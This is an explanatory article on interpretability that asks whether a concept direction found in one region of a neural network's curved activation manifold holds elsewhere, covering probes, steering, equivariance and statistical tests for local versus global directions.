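# Curved data manifolds in neural activation space, and whether a direction found in one region holds in the others

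## What is a data manifold, and what does it mean for a direction to encode a property?

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in successive layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation. An activation of 768 numbers marks a point in a 768-dimensional space, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. This space is called the layer's activation space. The activations of real inputs seem to lie in only a small part of it, a thin and possibly curved region that researchers call the data manifold.

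Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. Much of it assumes that a property of the input, such as an object's size or a statement's truth, corresponds to one direction in activation space. Researchers usually find this direction from a limited set of examples, which may all lie in one part of the manifold. If the manifold curves, a direction that tracks the property there may not track it elsewhere.

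### A photograph as a point

A colour photograph of a dog, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The Vision Transformer, an image network that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the picture into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels on a side. In the "Base" version of the network, a learned linear map turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers, and the network adds values that mark the patch's position in the picture. It also puts one extra list, the class token, in front of the others. Twelve layers then update all 197 lists. In each layer, an attention step moves information between the lists, and a small sub-network transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the class token's list represents the whole image, and a final classifier computes the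 label from it.

Those 768 numbers are the coordinates of the dog photograph's point in activation space. A second photograph of the same dog gives a different point, as does a photograph of a car. One could also read the class token after the sixth layer, or read a single patch, and each choice gives an activation space with its own geometry. The number of dimensions also varies between networks. The largest version of DINOv3, a 2025 image network, has 40 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per patch, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025).

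People can sometimes recognise what a single number in the list responds to. A neuron is the unit that computes one number of the activation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) examines how GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, processes a photograph of a Labrador, and describes several neurons that respond to floppy ears, each with a slightly different droopiness, length or surrounding. A change in one neuron moves the point along one axis of the space. A direction in general mixes all the axes, and is itself a list of 768 numbers that give the amount of movement along each one.

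### The manifold hypothesis

An image whose 150,528 pixel values were chosen at random would almost certainly look like static. Pictures that a camera could have taken make up a tiny part of pixel space, and they have neighbours that are also realistic. *Computational Analysis of Deformable Manifolds* (2020) uses the example of a film of a dog walking in a park. Two frames can be very close together in pixel space, but some images just as close do not look real. So only some directions from a realistic picture lead to other realistic pictures.

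The manifold hypothesis generalizes this observation. It says that real data lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A manifold is, roughly, a shape that looks flat from close up, as the ground does to someone standing on the Earth. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways a point can move while staying on it. A standard example is a set of 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 64 by 64 pixels and therefore a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Only three things vary between the pictures, two for the camera's position and one for the lighting, so the intrinsic dimension should be three. When *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimation methods to the set, six gave values between 3.5 and 5.9, one gave about 10 and one gave nearly 26. Estimates for real photographs, whose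 true intrinsic dimension is unknown, therefore deserve some caution.

*Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) says that machine learning often abuses the term "manifold", since nothing guarantees that a data set has the smoothness that mathematicians require. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls the manifold hypothesis controversial for natural images, though it reports experimental support for it on many image data sets. The data may also lie on more than one manifold. A single manifold has the same intrinsic dimension throughout, but Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that common image data sets fall into disconnected pieces whose intrinsic dimensions differ. "The data manifold" is best read as shorthand for whatever region the data occupy.

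Christopher Olah's essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) extends this idea from pixels to activations. Olah observed that gradually moving or enlarging an object in a picture, or gradually changing the light, traces a continuous curve in pixel space. Because a network's layers are continuous functions, the same change also traces a continuous curve in each activation space. On this view, the dog pictures form one manifold and the cat pictures another. The two start out tangled, and a classifier's task is to pull them apart until a flat boundary separates them. Olah proved that, under mild conditions, layers of one common type stretch and squash the space without cutting or folding it. He did not show what shape the manifolds of a large trained network have, which has to be measured.

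### Tangents, straight lines and geodesics

A sheet of paper has two dimensions, but a circle drawn on it has intrinsic dimension one, because a point on the circle can only move forward or back. The tangent direction at a point is the direction in which the circle runs there. For a point moving clockwise, this is right at the top of the circle and left at the bottom. An arrow pointing right therefore points forward at the top, backward at the bottom, and off the circle at the two sides.

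The surface of a globe has intrinsic dimension two, and the tangent directions at any point form a flat plane that touches the globe there. North is one of these directions. At the equator, north is parallel to the Earth's axis. Close to the North Pole, it is almost at right angles to the axis, and it points in opposite directions for two people standing on opposite sides of the pole. Each of them can follow north from where they stand, but no fixed arrow in three-dimensional space points north for both of them.

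Curvature similarly has little effect on distance between nearby points, but its effect can be large between points far apart. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points that stays on the manifold. Between two towns 100 kilometres apart, the geodesic is only about a metre longer than a straight tunnel through the ground. Between opposite points of the globe, the geodesic is about 20,000 kilometres long and the tunnel about 12,700, and the middle of the tunnel is the centre of the Earth, far from the surface. The same thing happens with photographs in pixel space. The midpoint of the straight line between two natural images is their pixel-by-pixel average, which, as *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) points out, is not a natural image.

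### Finding a direction and using it

Suppose a researcher wants a direction that encodes the size of the dog in a photograph. Size is the property, and everything else about the photograph (the breed, pose, background, and the fact that it shows a dog) is the content.

One way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. The researcher gathers photographs in which the dog fills the frame and others in which it is small, runs them through the network, averages each group's activations at one layer, and subtracts the second average from the first. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes the same method for truthfulness, subtracting the average activation of similar but false statements from that of several true ones. The resulting arrow from the second average to the first includes every difference between the two groups, including unintended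 ones. If the dogs that appear small mostly stand on grass and those that fill the frame mostly lie on sofas, part of the arrow represents the change from grass to sofa.

The other common tool is a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe gives one weight to each of the 768 numbers, and training adjusts the weights until the weighted sum is as close as possible to the dog's measured size. These 768 weights also form a direction. The researcher then tests the probe on photographs not used in training. Researchers often keep the probe this simple deliberately. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential study of sentence structure that used a linear probe so that a good result would reflect what the network had computed, rather than what the probe had learned by itself.

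Researchers often call the direction that either method produces a concept vector. They read the property from a new activation by projecting the activation onto this direction, which gives a single number. They can also change the property by adding a multiple of the direction to the activation partway through a run. The remaining layers then run on the modified activation. This is called steering.

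Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that displacement directions and readout directions are different mathematical objects, even though both can be written as lists of the same length. A displacement direction is the way the activation moves when the property changes and the content stays fixed. A readout direction is one such that projecting the activation onto it gives the property's value. If an engineer doubles the first number of every activation and adjusts the next layer so that the network's output stays the same, the first entry of the displacement direction doubles, while the first weight of the readout direction halves. Even a single difference of means can change its meaning within one analysis. Yao and colleagues point to a well-known study of how language models refuse requests, in which the researchers added a difference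 of means to activations, where its length matters, and also removed the activations' component along it, where only its orientation matters. Yao and colleagues accept that both operations are valid and object only to the unstated change of meaning.

A globe shows how much displacement and readout can differ. No single arrow points north everywhere on it, but height above the plane of the equator, measured along one readout direction, orders every place on Earth by latitude.

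A probe can find information in an activation that later layers don't use. Lee and colleagues therefore separate the claim that a property is linearly readable from the claim that the network relies on it. Only an intervention such as steering can provide evidence about the second claim.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The hypothesis behind these methods is that networks encode concepts as fixed directions in activation space, and that distance along a direction gives the concept's strength. Lee and colleagues trace the hypothesis's name to a 1976 cognitive science paper about people picturing numbers along a line. Its present meaning spread after Elhage and colleagues used the idea in a 2022 paper on small model networks. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that had used the term by the end of 2022, and 447 new ones in 2025.

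The idea that a direction can encode a property owes its appeal to word vectors, the lists of numbers that language networks assign to words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". A single arrow from male to female would then work for both pairs, and presumably for many others. How well this regularity held depended heavily on the test. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one evaluation and fewer than 30% in a larger and more varied one.

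Successful probes strengthened the case. Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The network did encode the pieces linearly, but by owner rather than colour. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites work by Marks and Tegmark in which a linear probe separated true from false statements across a range of topics. Steering offers a different kind of evidence, because it changes what the network does. In the best-known case, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model more likely to write about the bridge.

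If the hypothesis were true in general, interpretability would become much easier. The forum post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* describes the hope that researchers could measure any concept during a run, amplify it or delete it, and perhaps build a lie detector, all with addition and projection. The post describes itself as speculative and raises the worry that people may find linear structure because it is the only kind they can notice. A commenter added that researchers know linear algebra so well that they may use it whether or not it fits.

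Different people use strong and weak versions of the hypothesis. The strong version holds that all the features a network uses are directions. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version holds only that some features are directions, which is hard to refute because a defender can always say that a failed case was not one of those features. Both versions are compatible with manifolds, since a flat region is a manifold too, and a curved one can still have a good readout direction, as the globe does. Olah has moved from the manifold picture towards the linear one, writing in an online discussion of the post *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025) that he had made little progress in a decade of thinking about networks topologically and had had more success with linear representations.

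### From dogs to cars

The "larger" direction that the researcher found from photographs of dogs works on new photographs of dogs. The projection onto it rises as the dog fills more of the frame, and adding the direction makes the later layers respond as if the dog were bigger. For a photograph of a car, the projection might also rise with the car's size, or it might stay flat, or it might respond to something that goes with size in dogs but not in cars, such as how much fur is visible. Adding the direction might shift the activation to that of a larger car, or it might push it off the manifold, to a point that no photograph produces.

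A local direction is one that has been estimated from and tested on inputs in one region of the manifold. A global direction encodes the property for every input on the manifold. The direction's 768 numbers don't show which kind it is, and neither does testing it on held-out photographs of more dogs. Pooling the classes helps less than one might expect, because a probe could pass the test by working well for most kinds of object and badly for a few. Lee and colleagues describe a test where this could happen, in which Reizinger and colleagues checked whether linear probes can predict annotations such as object size from the activations of two image networks better than chance.

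Lee and colleagues therefore hold that a claim of linear representation is true or false only for a specified model, layer, property and set of inputs. For example, "size is a direction" can be true for photographs of dogs but false for a larger set that also includes photographs of cars. If a direction encodes size for every photograph in the larger set, it also encodes size for the photographs of dogs.

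## When could one direction track a property everywhere?

One "larger" direction can serve both dogs and cars only if the network arranges its activations in a particular way. The network's activation is a function f(s, c) of the property s, here the object's size, and the content c. This notation assumes that we can change the size without changing the content, which is easy with computer-rendered images and hard with photographs.

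### The form that a global direction requires

Suppose there is a fixed list of numbers v such that enlarging the object by any amount δ, from any starting size and with any content, adds δ·v to the activation:

f(s + δ, c) = f(s, c) + δ·v, for every s, c and δ.

This is equivariance along a direction. The activation changes in step with the property, and always by the same amount in the same direction. The condition settles the form of f almost completely. Let r(c) be the activation for content c at size 0. Raising the size from 0 to s adds s·v, so

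f(s, c) = s·v + r(c).

Conversely, any f of this form meets the condition, since replacing s by s + δ adds δ·v to f. An object of size 0 would be invisible, but any other reference size works equally well, because changing it only adds a fixed multiple of v to r(c).

The equation puts no restriction on r(c), so curvature alone doesn't rule out a global direction. When a curtain hangs from a wavy rail, for example, the cloth turns from fold to fold, but "up" is the same direction everywhere on it. The rail corresponds to r(c), and it can bend by any amount or break into separate pieces without changing which way is up. Goodfire makes a related point in a footnote, calling the term "linear" ambiguous and noting that some principled definitions allow curved geometry.

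Whether the condition holds also depends on the scale used to measure the property. If the network encodes the logarithm of size, then f(s, c) = log(s)·v + r(c), and growing from 10% to 20% of the frame moves the activation as far as growing from 20% to 40%. The activation still moves along a straight line as size changes, but the condition fails when size is measured in per cent and holds when it is measured on a logarithmic scale.

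### Two ways for the displacement to change

The displacement direction at a point is the derivative of f with respect to s. A global displacement direction exists when this derivative is the same everywhere. The derivative can vary in two ways.

The direction can turn as the property changes. Suppose the activation for size s and category c is f(s, c) = u(s) + r(c), where u(s) traces a curve. The activation then moves in one direction from small to medium and in another from medium to large, but the curve has the same shape for dogs and cars.

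The direction can also differ between contents. Then f(s, c) = s·v(c) + r(c). As size increases, activations for dogs move along one straight line and activations for cars move along another that points in a different direction. A network may do both at once.

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) studies a more general form of the sum u(s) + r(c), with one vector for each value of each factor, and calls such activations decomposable. Ten sizes and 100 contents make 1,000 combinations, but if the activations are decomposable, sums of only 110 vectors produce all of them. An arbitrary set of 1,000 activations would almost never have this structure, so if a trained network has it, something about the data or the training must have produced it.

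The distance between classes does not determine whether either failure occurs. If the activations for cars are an exact copy of those for dogs, shifted by one fixed offset, the dogs' size direction works perfectly on cars, however large the offset is. The same direction can fail on cats even if their activations lie right next to those for dogs, because cat activations may shift at right angles to it as size increases.

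### Circles and helices

The unit circle is the simplest manifold on which the displacement changes direction. Suppose the property is an object's pose, measured as an angle θ, and the activation is (cos θ, sin θ). At 0° the activation is (1, 0) and the tangent points along (0, 1). A researcher whose pictures all show poses near 0° would conclude that (0, 1) is the pose direction.

Projecting an activation onto this direction gives sin θ. Turning the object from 0° to 30° raises this reading by 0.50, from 30° to 60° by 0.37, and from 60° to 90° by only 0.13. The reading falls beyond 90°. Yet its slope stays within 4% of its initial value for the first 15°, so a test on new pictures from that range would reveal almost no problem with the direction.

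Steering along the tangent also misses the target. The arc from 0° to 90° has length 1.57. Adding 1.57 times (0, 1) to the starting point gives (1, 1.57), which lies at an angle of 57.5° and a distance of 1.86 from the centre. Adding a larger multiple of the tangent still never reaches 90°. A straight line between the two end points does better on the angle, since its midpoint (0.5, 0.5) lies at 45°. But the midpoint is 0.71 from the centre, well inside the circle, where no real input produces an activation.

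A single direction can track the angle over half the circle but not all of it. The readout along (0, 1), for example, rises all the way from −90° to 90°. After a full 360° turn, however, the object looks as it did at the start, so the activation and any reading computed from it return to their starting values. If the reading rose somewhere, it must have fallen somewhere else. The same holds for any closed loop in any number of dimensions. A fixed displacement fails for a similar reason. If each of twelve 30° turns added the same v, then 12·v would have to be zero, and so would v. Two readouts together do recover the angle. Yao and colleagues mention the circles that language models use for days and months as structures for which no single direction suffices.

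A helix, the shape of a corkscrew, avoids the problem because it never closes. Suppose the property is hours since midnight on Monday, and the network represents the time of day on a circle while a third coordinate grows steadily with the hours. Projecting onto the direction (0, 0, 1), the axis of the helix, gives the correct elapsed time over any number of days. The displacement direction still rotates around the axis once every 24 hours. Moving an activation along the axis takes it off the helix unless the move equals a whole number of days. Such shapes may occur in practice, since Lee and colleagues list a study that found that three language models represent the numbers in two-digit addition as a spiral.

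A readout thus requires much less than a fixed displacement. For the reading along a direction w to rise by one unit per unit of s, the displacement must have a projection of 1 onto w at every point, but its component perpendicular to w can vary freely from point to point.

### One readout for many classes

The same freedom matters when the displacement differs between classes. Suppose there are K classes, and the activation in class k is s·v_k + r_k, where the direction v_k and the offset r_k are specific to that class. Let the K directions be orthonormal, so each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. The size direction for dogs is then at right angles to the size direction for cars.

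We can use the sum of these vectors, w = v_1 + v_2 + … + v_K, as a readout. In the dot product of w with any v_k, v_k itself contributes 1 and the other K − 1 vectors contribute 0, so the reading rises with slope 1 in every class.

The length of w is √K, so its cosine with each v_k is 1/√K. This is 0.5 with four classes and 0.1 with 100, an angle of 84°. A probe can therefore track size with the correct slope in all 100 classes while being almost perpendicular to the direction in which size moves the activation in each one. Steering a dog's activation by adding w moves it one unit along the dogs' direction, but also one unit along each of the 99 others. The effect of those extra movements depends on the later layers.

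A common readout doesn't always exist. If dogs move along v as they grow and cars move along −v, every readout that rises for dogs falls for cars. Nor can any readout rise along all of three directions spaced 120° apart in a plane, because they add up to zero. In general, a readout that rises in every class exists unless some weighted average of the displacement directions is zero.

Rescaling the axes, as in the earlier example of the doubled first number, leaves the slope in the K-class example at 1 but changes the cosine from 1/√K. A suitable rescaling could even make all K displacement directions nearly parallel. The angle between a probe and a displacement therefore depends partly on the coordinates. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule converts readouts into displacements consistently under every invertible change of coordinates without an inner product, which defines lengths and angles.

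The distinction also appears in work on the linear representation hypothesis. According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues divided the hypothesis into three claims about pairs of opposites such as "king" and "queen": all the pairs share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a steering vector can change it. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable inner product unites the three claims, though their theory covers only a language model's last layer. In the K-class example, a probe measures the slope correctly, but no single steering vector reproduces the displacement in every class.

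A reading can have the correct slope and still be wrong, because each class has its own starting value. In class k the reading is s + w·r_k. Suppose that sizes run from 0 to 1, and that w·r_k is 0 for dogs and 5 for cars. A threshold of 0.5 then separates large dogs from small ones but labels every car as large. A global displacement direction doesn't prevent this, because r(c) may vary along v. A single threshold works everywhere if w·r(c) is the same for all contents. The simplest case is when all differences between contents are at right angles to v, because the researcher can then project onto v itself.

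Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give one reason a network might have this arrangement. They consider concepts with two values each, such as "cat" and "no cat", and linear probes trained on only some combinations of these values. They require the probes to classify every combination correctly, including those absent from training, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted selection of combinations they were trained on. If the probes are trained by gradient descent with a standard classification loss, these requirements imply that each activation is a sum of one vector per concept and that the displacements of different concepts are at right angles.

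The proof mainly uses the fact that such training ends up with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two values. If the predictions don't depend on the selection, every training example must lie exactly on the edge of the margin, so changing another concept can't change an example's distance from the boundary. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse in the same setting, that this geometry is enough for the probes to generalize.

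The requirement of identical probabilities is strict, and the paper describes it as an idealization. The theorem is also about concepts with two values, which have only one step between them. It therefore addresses whether that step differs between contents, but not whether the direction turns as a property grows. Existing networks only partly meet the condition. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of image networks, sums of one vector per concept value accounted for 40 to 60% of the variance that the probes could use, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Networks with a higher share also classified unseen combinations more accurately. The vectors for ordered and continuous properties typically fitted into four dimensions or fewer, and often into two, so they could lie on a curve or a straight line.

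### Properties that act through a matrix

Adding a fixed vector is only one way for an activation to change in step with a property. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from a wider notion. They describe the changes that a scene can undergo as a group, which is a set of changes that one can combine and undo, such as all the turns of an object. Let x be the state of the scene and g a change from the group. The encoding f is equivariant if every g has a matching operation on activations, such that

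g·f(x) = f(g·x).

Changing the scene and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then applying the operation to its activation. If the operation is "add δ·v", this is equivariance along a direction.

Higgins and colleagues call a representation disentangled if activation space splits into subspaces, one for each kind of change, and each change affects only its own subspace. A subspace may have several dimensions. If every change is also multiplication by a matrix, they call the representation linear. Adding a fixed nonzero vector isn't linear in this sense, because it moves the zero vector, which multiplication by a matrix never does. So "linear" means something different here than in the linear representation hypothesis.

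Higgins and colleagues use the example of a small grid on which an object moves up, down, left or right, and changes colour in steps round a colour wheel. If the object leaves on one side, it comes back on the opposite side. They trained CCI-VAE, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. It gave horizontal position, vertical position and colour approximately one axis each, so every move became a shift along an axis. But the wrap-around was lost, because opposite edges of the grid ended up at opposite ends of an axis. The researchers therefore propose representing each of the three properties as a circle instead, which takes two numbers. On a grid N squares wide, one step to the right turns the horizontal circle by 360/N degrees, and the same 2×2 rotation matrix performs this turn from any starting position.

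Such a matrix M is the same for every input, but it moves an activation z by Mz − z, which depends on z. For example, the matrix for a quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), a displacement of (−1, 1). It takes (0, 1) to (−1, 0), a displacement of (−1, −1), at right angles to the first. A rotation can therefore act linearly without moving every activation in the same direction. It does so in the small image networks for which *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) fitted a single matrix to 90° turns.

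Rotation in three dimensions adds a further difficulty because the order of the turns matters. Tipping a book forward by 90° and then rolling it to the right by 90° leaves it in a different pose than rolling it first and then tipping it. Higgins and colleagues conclude that rotations about the three axes can't have separate subspaces and must share one. Because order matters, each turn also can't add a fixed vector to the activation. If tipping always added a and rolling always added b, both orders would add a + b, and the network would assign the same activation to two different poses.

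### The topological objection

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) argue in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* that requiring separate subspaces is too strict. They prove that no continuous encoder can confine the effect of a finite group to its own subspace if it has to handle every possible image.

The paper's smallest example uses images of three pixels. A shift moves each pixel's brightness one place to the right, and the last pixel's brightness to the front. Repeated shifts turn (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0), then (0, 0, 1), then back into (1, 0, 0). The subspace for position should record only how far an image has shifted, so shifting any image should produce the same three points there. But the black image (0, 0, 0) is the same after every shift, so it has only one activation and can't produce three points.

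Nearly symmetric images are also a problem. Turning an equilateral triangle with a tiny dent in one corner by 120° hardly changes the picture, but the part of the activation that encodes the angle has to jump by a third of a turn. The encoder therefore can't be continuous near the perfect triangle. The general proof uses the same idea. The subspace for the group's effect would contain only a few separate points, while the space of all images is connected, and a continuous function can't map a connected space onto several separate points.

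The proof assumes that the encoder accepts every array of pixel values and loses no information. Real photographs fill a small part of pixel space, and classifiers discard much of the information in them, so the theorem doesn't determine how a trained network represents dogs and cars. But even with real photographs, no single v fits both a plain ball and a dog if the network encodes the dog's pose at all. Turning the ball on the spot doesn't change the picture, so the displacement is zero, while turning the dog has to move the activation.

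Bouchacourt and colleagues also found a direction that worked for one class but failed for many. They trained variational autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct pictures as CCI-VAE does, on handwritten digits in ten orientations. When all the digits were 4s, changing one number in the compressed code mostly just rotated the reconstructed digit. When the data contained all ten digits, no single number did this, and the effect of a rotation spread over many dimensions of the code. In another experiment, they told the network the angle and made rotation act on just two numbers in the code. The network then rotated some digits correctly and failed on others. After training on 2,000 simple shapes, it often replaced a shape with a stereotyped one. They accept that a larger network trained for longer might succeed.

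Bouchacourt and colleagues instead keep equivariance but give up the separate subspaces, so each kind of change acts through a matrix on the whole activation. For an object with twelve orientations, the activation can consist of groups of twelve numbers. Rotating the object by 30° shifts each number one place along its group and moves the last number to the front. This solves the problem of symmetric images. The black image can have twelve equal numbers in each group, which the shift leaves unchanged, and the triangle can have a pattern that repeats every four places, so a 120° rotation restores it. A one-layer encoder with such a matrix learned to rotate simple shapes, but it failed when rotation could act on only two numbers. The evidence is limited to simple shapes and digits with a finite number of positions, and they leave continuous rotation and rotation out of the picture plane to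 later work.

For an activation of 768 numbers, a matrix of this kind has almost 590,000 entries, while a direction has 768. Averaging the displacement over many dog photographs gives Mz − z, where z is the average dog activation. This displacement is correct for cars only to the extent that M moves the average car activation in the same way.

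## How can one test whether a direction is local or global?

To test whether a "larger" direction found on dogs holds for other classes, a researcher can train a size readout on some classes and test it on others, compare how activations move as size increases in different classes, add the direction to activations from another class, or check whether the edited activations still lie near real ones. These tests can disagree, because a direction may predict size correctly for cars but fail to change it when added to their activations.

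### Reading the property in a class left out of training

Researchers usually test a probe on photographs set aside at random, so every class occurs in both the training and the test data. To find out whether a readout is global, they have to set aside whole classes. In the earlier example of K classes with size directions at right angles, the sum of all K directions would test as a good readout on a random split of the photographs. But if a probe is trained without class K, nothing in its training data would lead it to include v_K, and without v_K its reading doesn't change with size in that class.

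In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of test into a measure called cross-condition generalisation performance. They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys, so the activation is a list of firing rates. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and then had to release a button or keep holding it. The correct response depended on a context that switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. One of these divisions separates the two contexts. For each division, the researchers trained a linear classifier on three conditions from each group, tested it on the remaining two, and averaged the accuracy over all choices of training conditions.

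An ordinary classifier, trained on some trials from every condition, read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy in the second after an image appeared, but the cross-condition score was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, before the neurons had responded to the image, ordinary accuracy was also about 90%, and the cross-condition score was about 80%. Ordinary accuracy therefore didn't distinguish the readout that transferred from the one that didn't.

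Bernardi and colleagues found a similar gap in a small network they trained to output whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. A linear classifier could separate any four of the digits from the other four almost perfectly, but the cross-condition score was above chance only for the two divisions the network had learned to output.

A classifier can score well on a held-out condition by chance. If each condition forms a tight cluster, the classifier puts nearly all of a held-out cluster on one side of its boundary, so its accuracy on that cluster is close to either 0 or 100%. Testing more examples from the same cluster, such as thousands of photographs of cars, doesn't solve this, because they all belong to one held-out class. Bernardi and colleagues therefore compared their scores with those from artificial data, in which they moved the eight clusters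 to random positions but kept the overall spread and much of the structure within each cluster.

For a graded property such as size, reporting the slope, scatter and offset of the reading separately helps. Success in held-out classes is evidence for a shared readout, but not for a shared displacement. Failure shows that the tested readout is local, though another might work everywhere. Researchers can check this by training one readout on all the classes and examining its results in each class separately.

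### Comparing displacement directions

The second test estimates the displacement in each region and computes the cosine between the estimates. The parallelism score of Bernardi and colleagues extends this test to several conditions. They split the conditions into two groups, pair each condition in one group with one in the other, and take the displacement between the average activations of each pair. With four pairs, the score is the average cosine over the six possible comparisons between displacements. They try all 24 pairings and keep the highest average, because they didn't want to assume which conditions belong together. Keeping the highest average also raises the score of random data, so they estimate chance by repeating the calculation on shuffled trials.

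Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, connect the cosine to the transfer of a probe. Suppose a researcher takes the difference of means between squares and circles among red objects, and uses it to classify blue ones. Let u be the displacement between the two shapes among blue objects, σ the spread of blue activations along the probe, and α the cosine between the red and the blue displacement. If the readings are roughly normally distributed, the error rate is about

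Φ(−α·‖u‖ / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ‖u‖/2σ = 3, the error is 0.1% at a cosine of 1, 7% at 0.5, 27% at 0.2 and 50% at 0. Two displacements can thus be 60° apart while the probe still classifies 93% of the blue objects correctly. The formula assumes that the researcher first centres the readings midway between blue squares and blue circles, so it leaves out errors from a wrong offset.

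The cosine falls below 1 when shape and colour interact. Write the displacement as m + i for red objects and m − i for blue ones, where m is the shared part and i the interaction. If the two parts are at right angles and ν = ‖i‖²/‖m‖², then

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

An interaction 58% as long as the shared part already brings the cosine down to 0.5.

Experiments show that the cosine and probe transfer are only loosely related. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) reports that image models with more parallel shape directions tended to recognise shapes better outside the training distribution. Yang and colleagues examined 18 concepts, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish translation, in the language model Gemma 4 E2B. Removing one nonlinear operation just before the layer they measured made the displacements more parallel for all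 18 concepts, but raised the accuracy of transferred probes by only about one percentage point on average.

Bernardi and colleagues explain why even parallel displacements don't guarantee transfer. The held-out conditions may lie much closer together than the training conditions, so noise hides the difference between them. Noise that is larger in some directions than in others can also tilt a trained classifier away from the displacement. And if the step from one class to another runs partly along the property's direction, the boundary fitted to the first class is in the wrong place for the second.

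### How noise imitates curvature

A low cosine is also what one would expect from too few photographs. Suppose the true displacement s is exactly the same for dogs and cars, but the estimates are s + n₁ and s + n₂, where the two errors are independent and each is r times as long as s. In a space with many dimensions, independent errors are nearly at right angles to each other and to s. The dot product of the estimates is then about ‖s‖², and each has length ‖s‖·√(1 + r²), so the expected cosine is about

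1/(1 + r²).

This is 0.8 at r = 0.5, 0.5 at r = 1 and 0.2 at r = 2.

Such values of r are easy to reach. Suppose each of 768 coordinates has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs, and the true displacement has length 4. A difference of means from 96 large and 96 small dogs has a squared error of about 2·768/96 = 16, so the error is about as long as the displacement. With the same number of car photographs, the cosine is about 0.5, and a researcher might conclude that the direction turns by 60° between the classes. With ten times as many photographs of each class, the cosine rises to 0.91.

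A split-half correction can separate the two explanations. The researcher divides the dogs at random into two halves, estimates the displacement in each, and takes the cosine between them, which shows how far noise alone lowers it. The same procedure gives a value for the cars. The estimate of the true cosine is then

cosine between dogs and cars / √(cosine between dog halves × cosine between car halves).

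All the estimates must come from halves of the data, because an estimate from the full set contains less noise. Suppose the directions from the two dog halves have a cosine of 0.5, those from the two car halves have a cosine of 0.8, and those from a dog half and a car half have a cosine of 0.6. The corrected cosine is then 0.6/√(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.95, which reduces the angle from 53° to 18°. One should average over many random splits. If the halves barely agree with each other, the correction divides by a number near zero and the result is unusable.

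The correction removes only errors that are independent between the halves. If large dogs mostly lie on sofas, both halves contain the same change in background from grass to sofa, which inflates their agreement. Photographs of the same dog in both halves cause a similar problem.

Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a typical deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.036 for 768 dimensions. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore far above chance, even though the directions are 78° apart. This formula assumes that all directions are equally likely. If the activations vary mainly in 20 dimensions, chance cosines of about ±0.22 are typical, so it is safer to estimate the chance level by shuffling the size labels within each class and repeating the whole calculation.

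### Filters and patterns

The choice of vectors to compare also matters. Suppose the activation for a picture of a dog has two coordinates, (s + b, b), where s is the dog's size and b is the brightness of the background. Increasing the size moves the activation along (1, 0). Researchers call this displacement direction a pattern. The best direction for reading out size, called a filter, is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes the brightness. The filter and the pattern are 45° apart in this example.

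Now suppose that a car's activation is (s, b). Its pattern is (1, 0), as for dogs. Its best filter is also (1, 0), which differs from the best filter for dogs. The cosine between the two filters is 0.71, which would suggest that the size direction turns, although only the influence of the background has changed. The second test should therefore compare patterns.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues made this distinction between patterns and filters for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs a pattern, because the surgeon must know where a brain function originates. A filter is better for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, since the device needs an accurate reading. Multiplying a filter w by the covariance matrix Σ of the data gives the pattern a = Σw. *An Examination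 of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* does this for its classifiers. Yao and colleagues proved that such a conversion needs an inner product, which the covariance matrix supplies.

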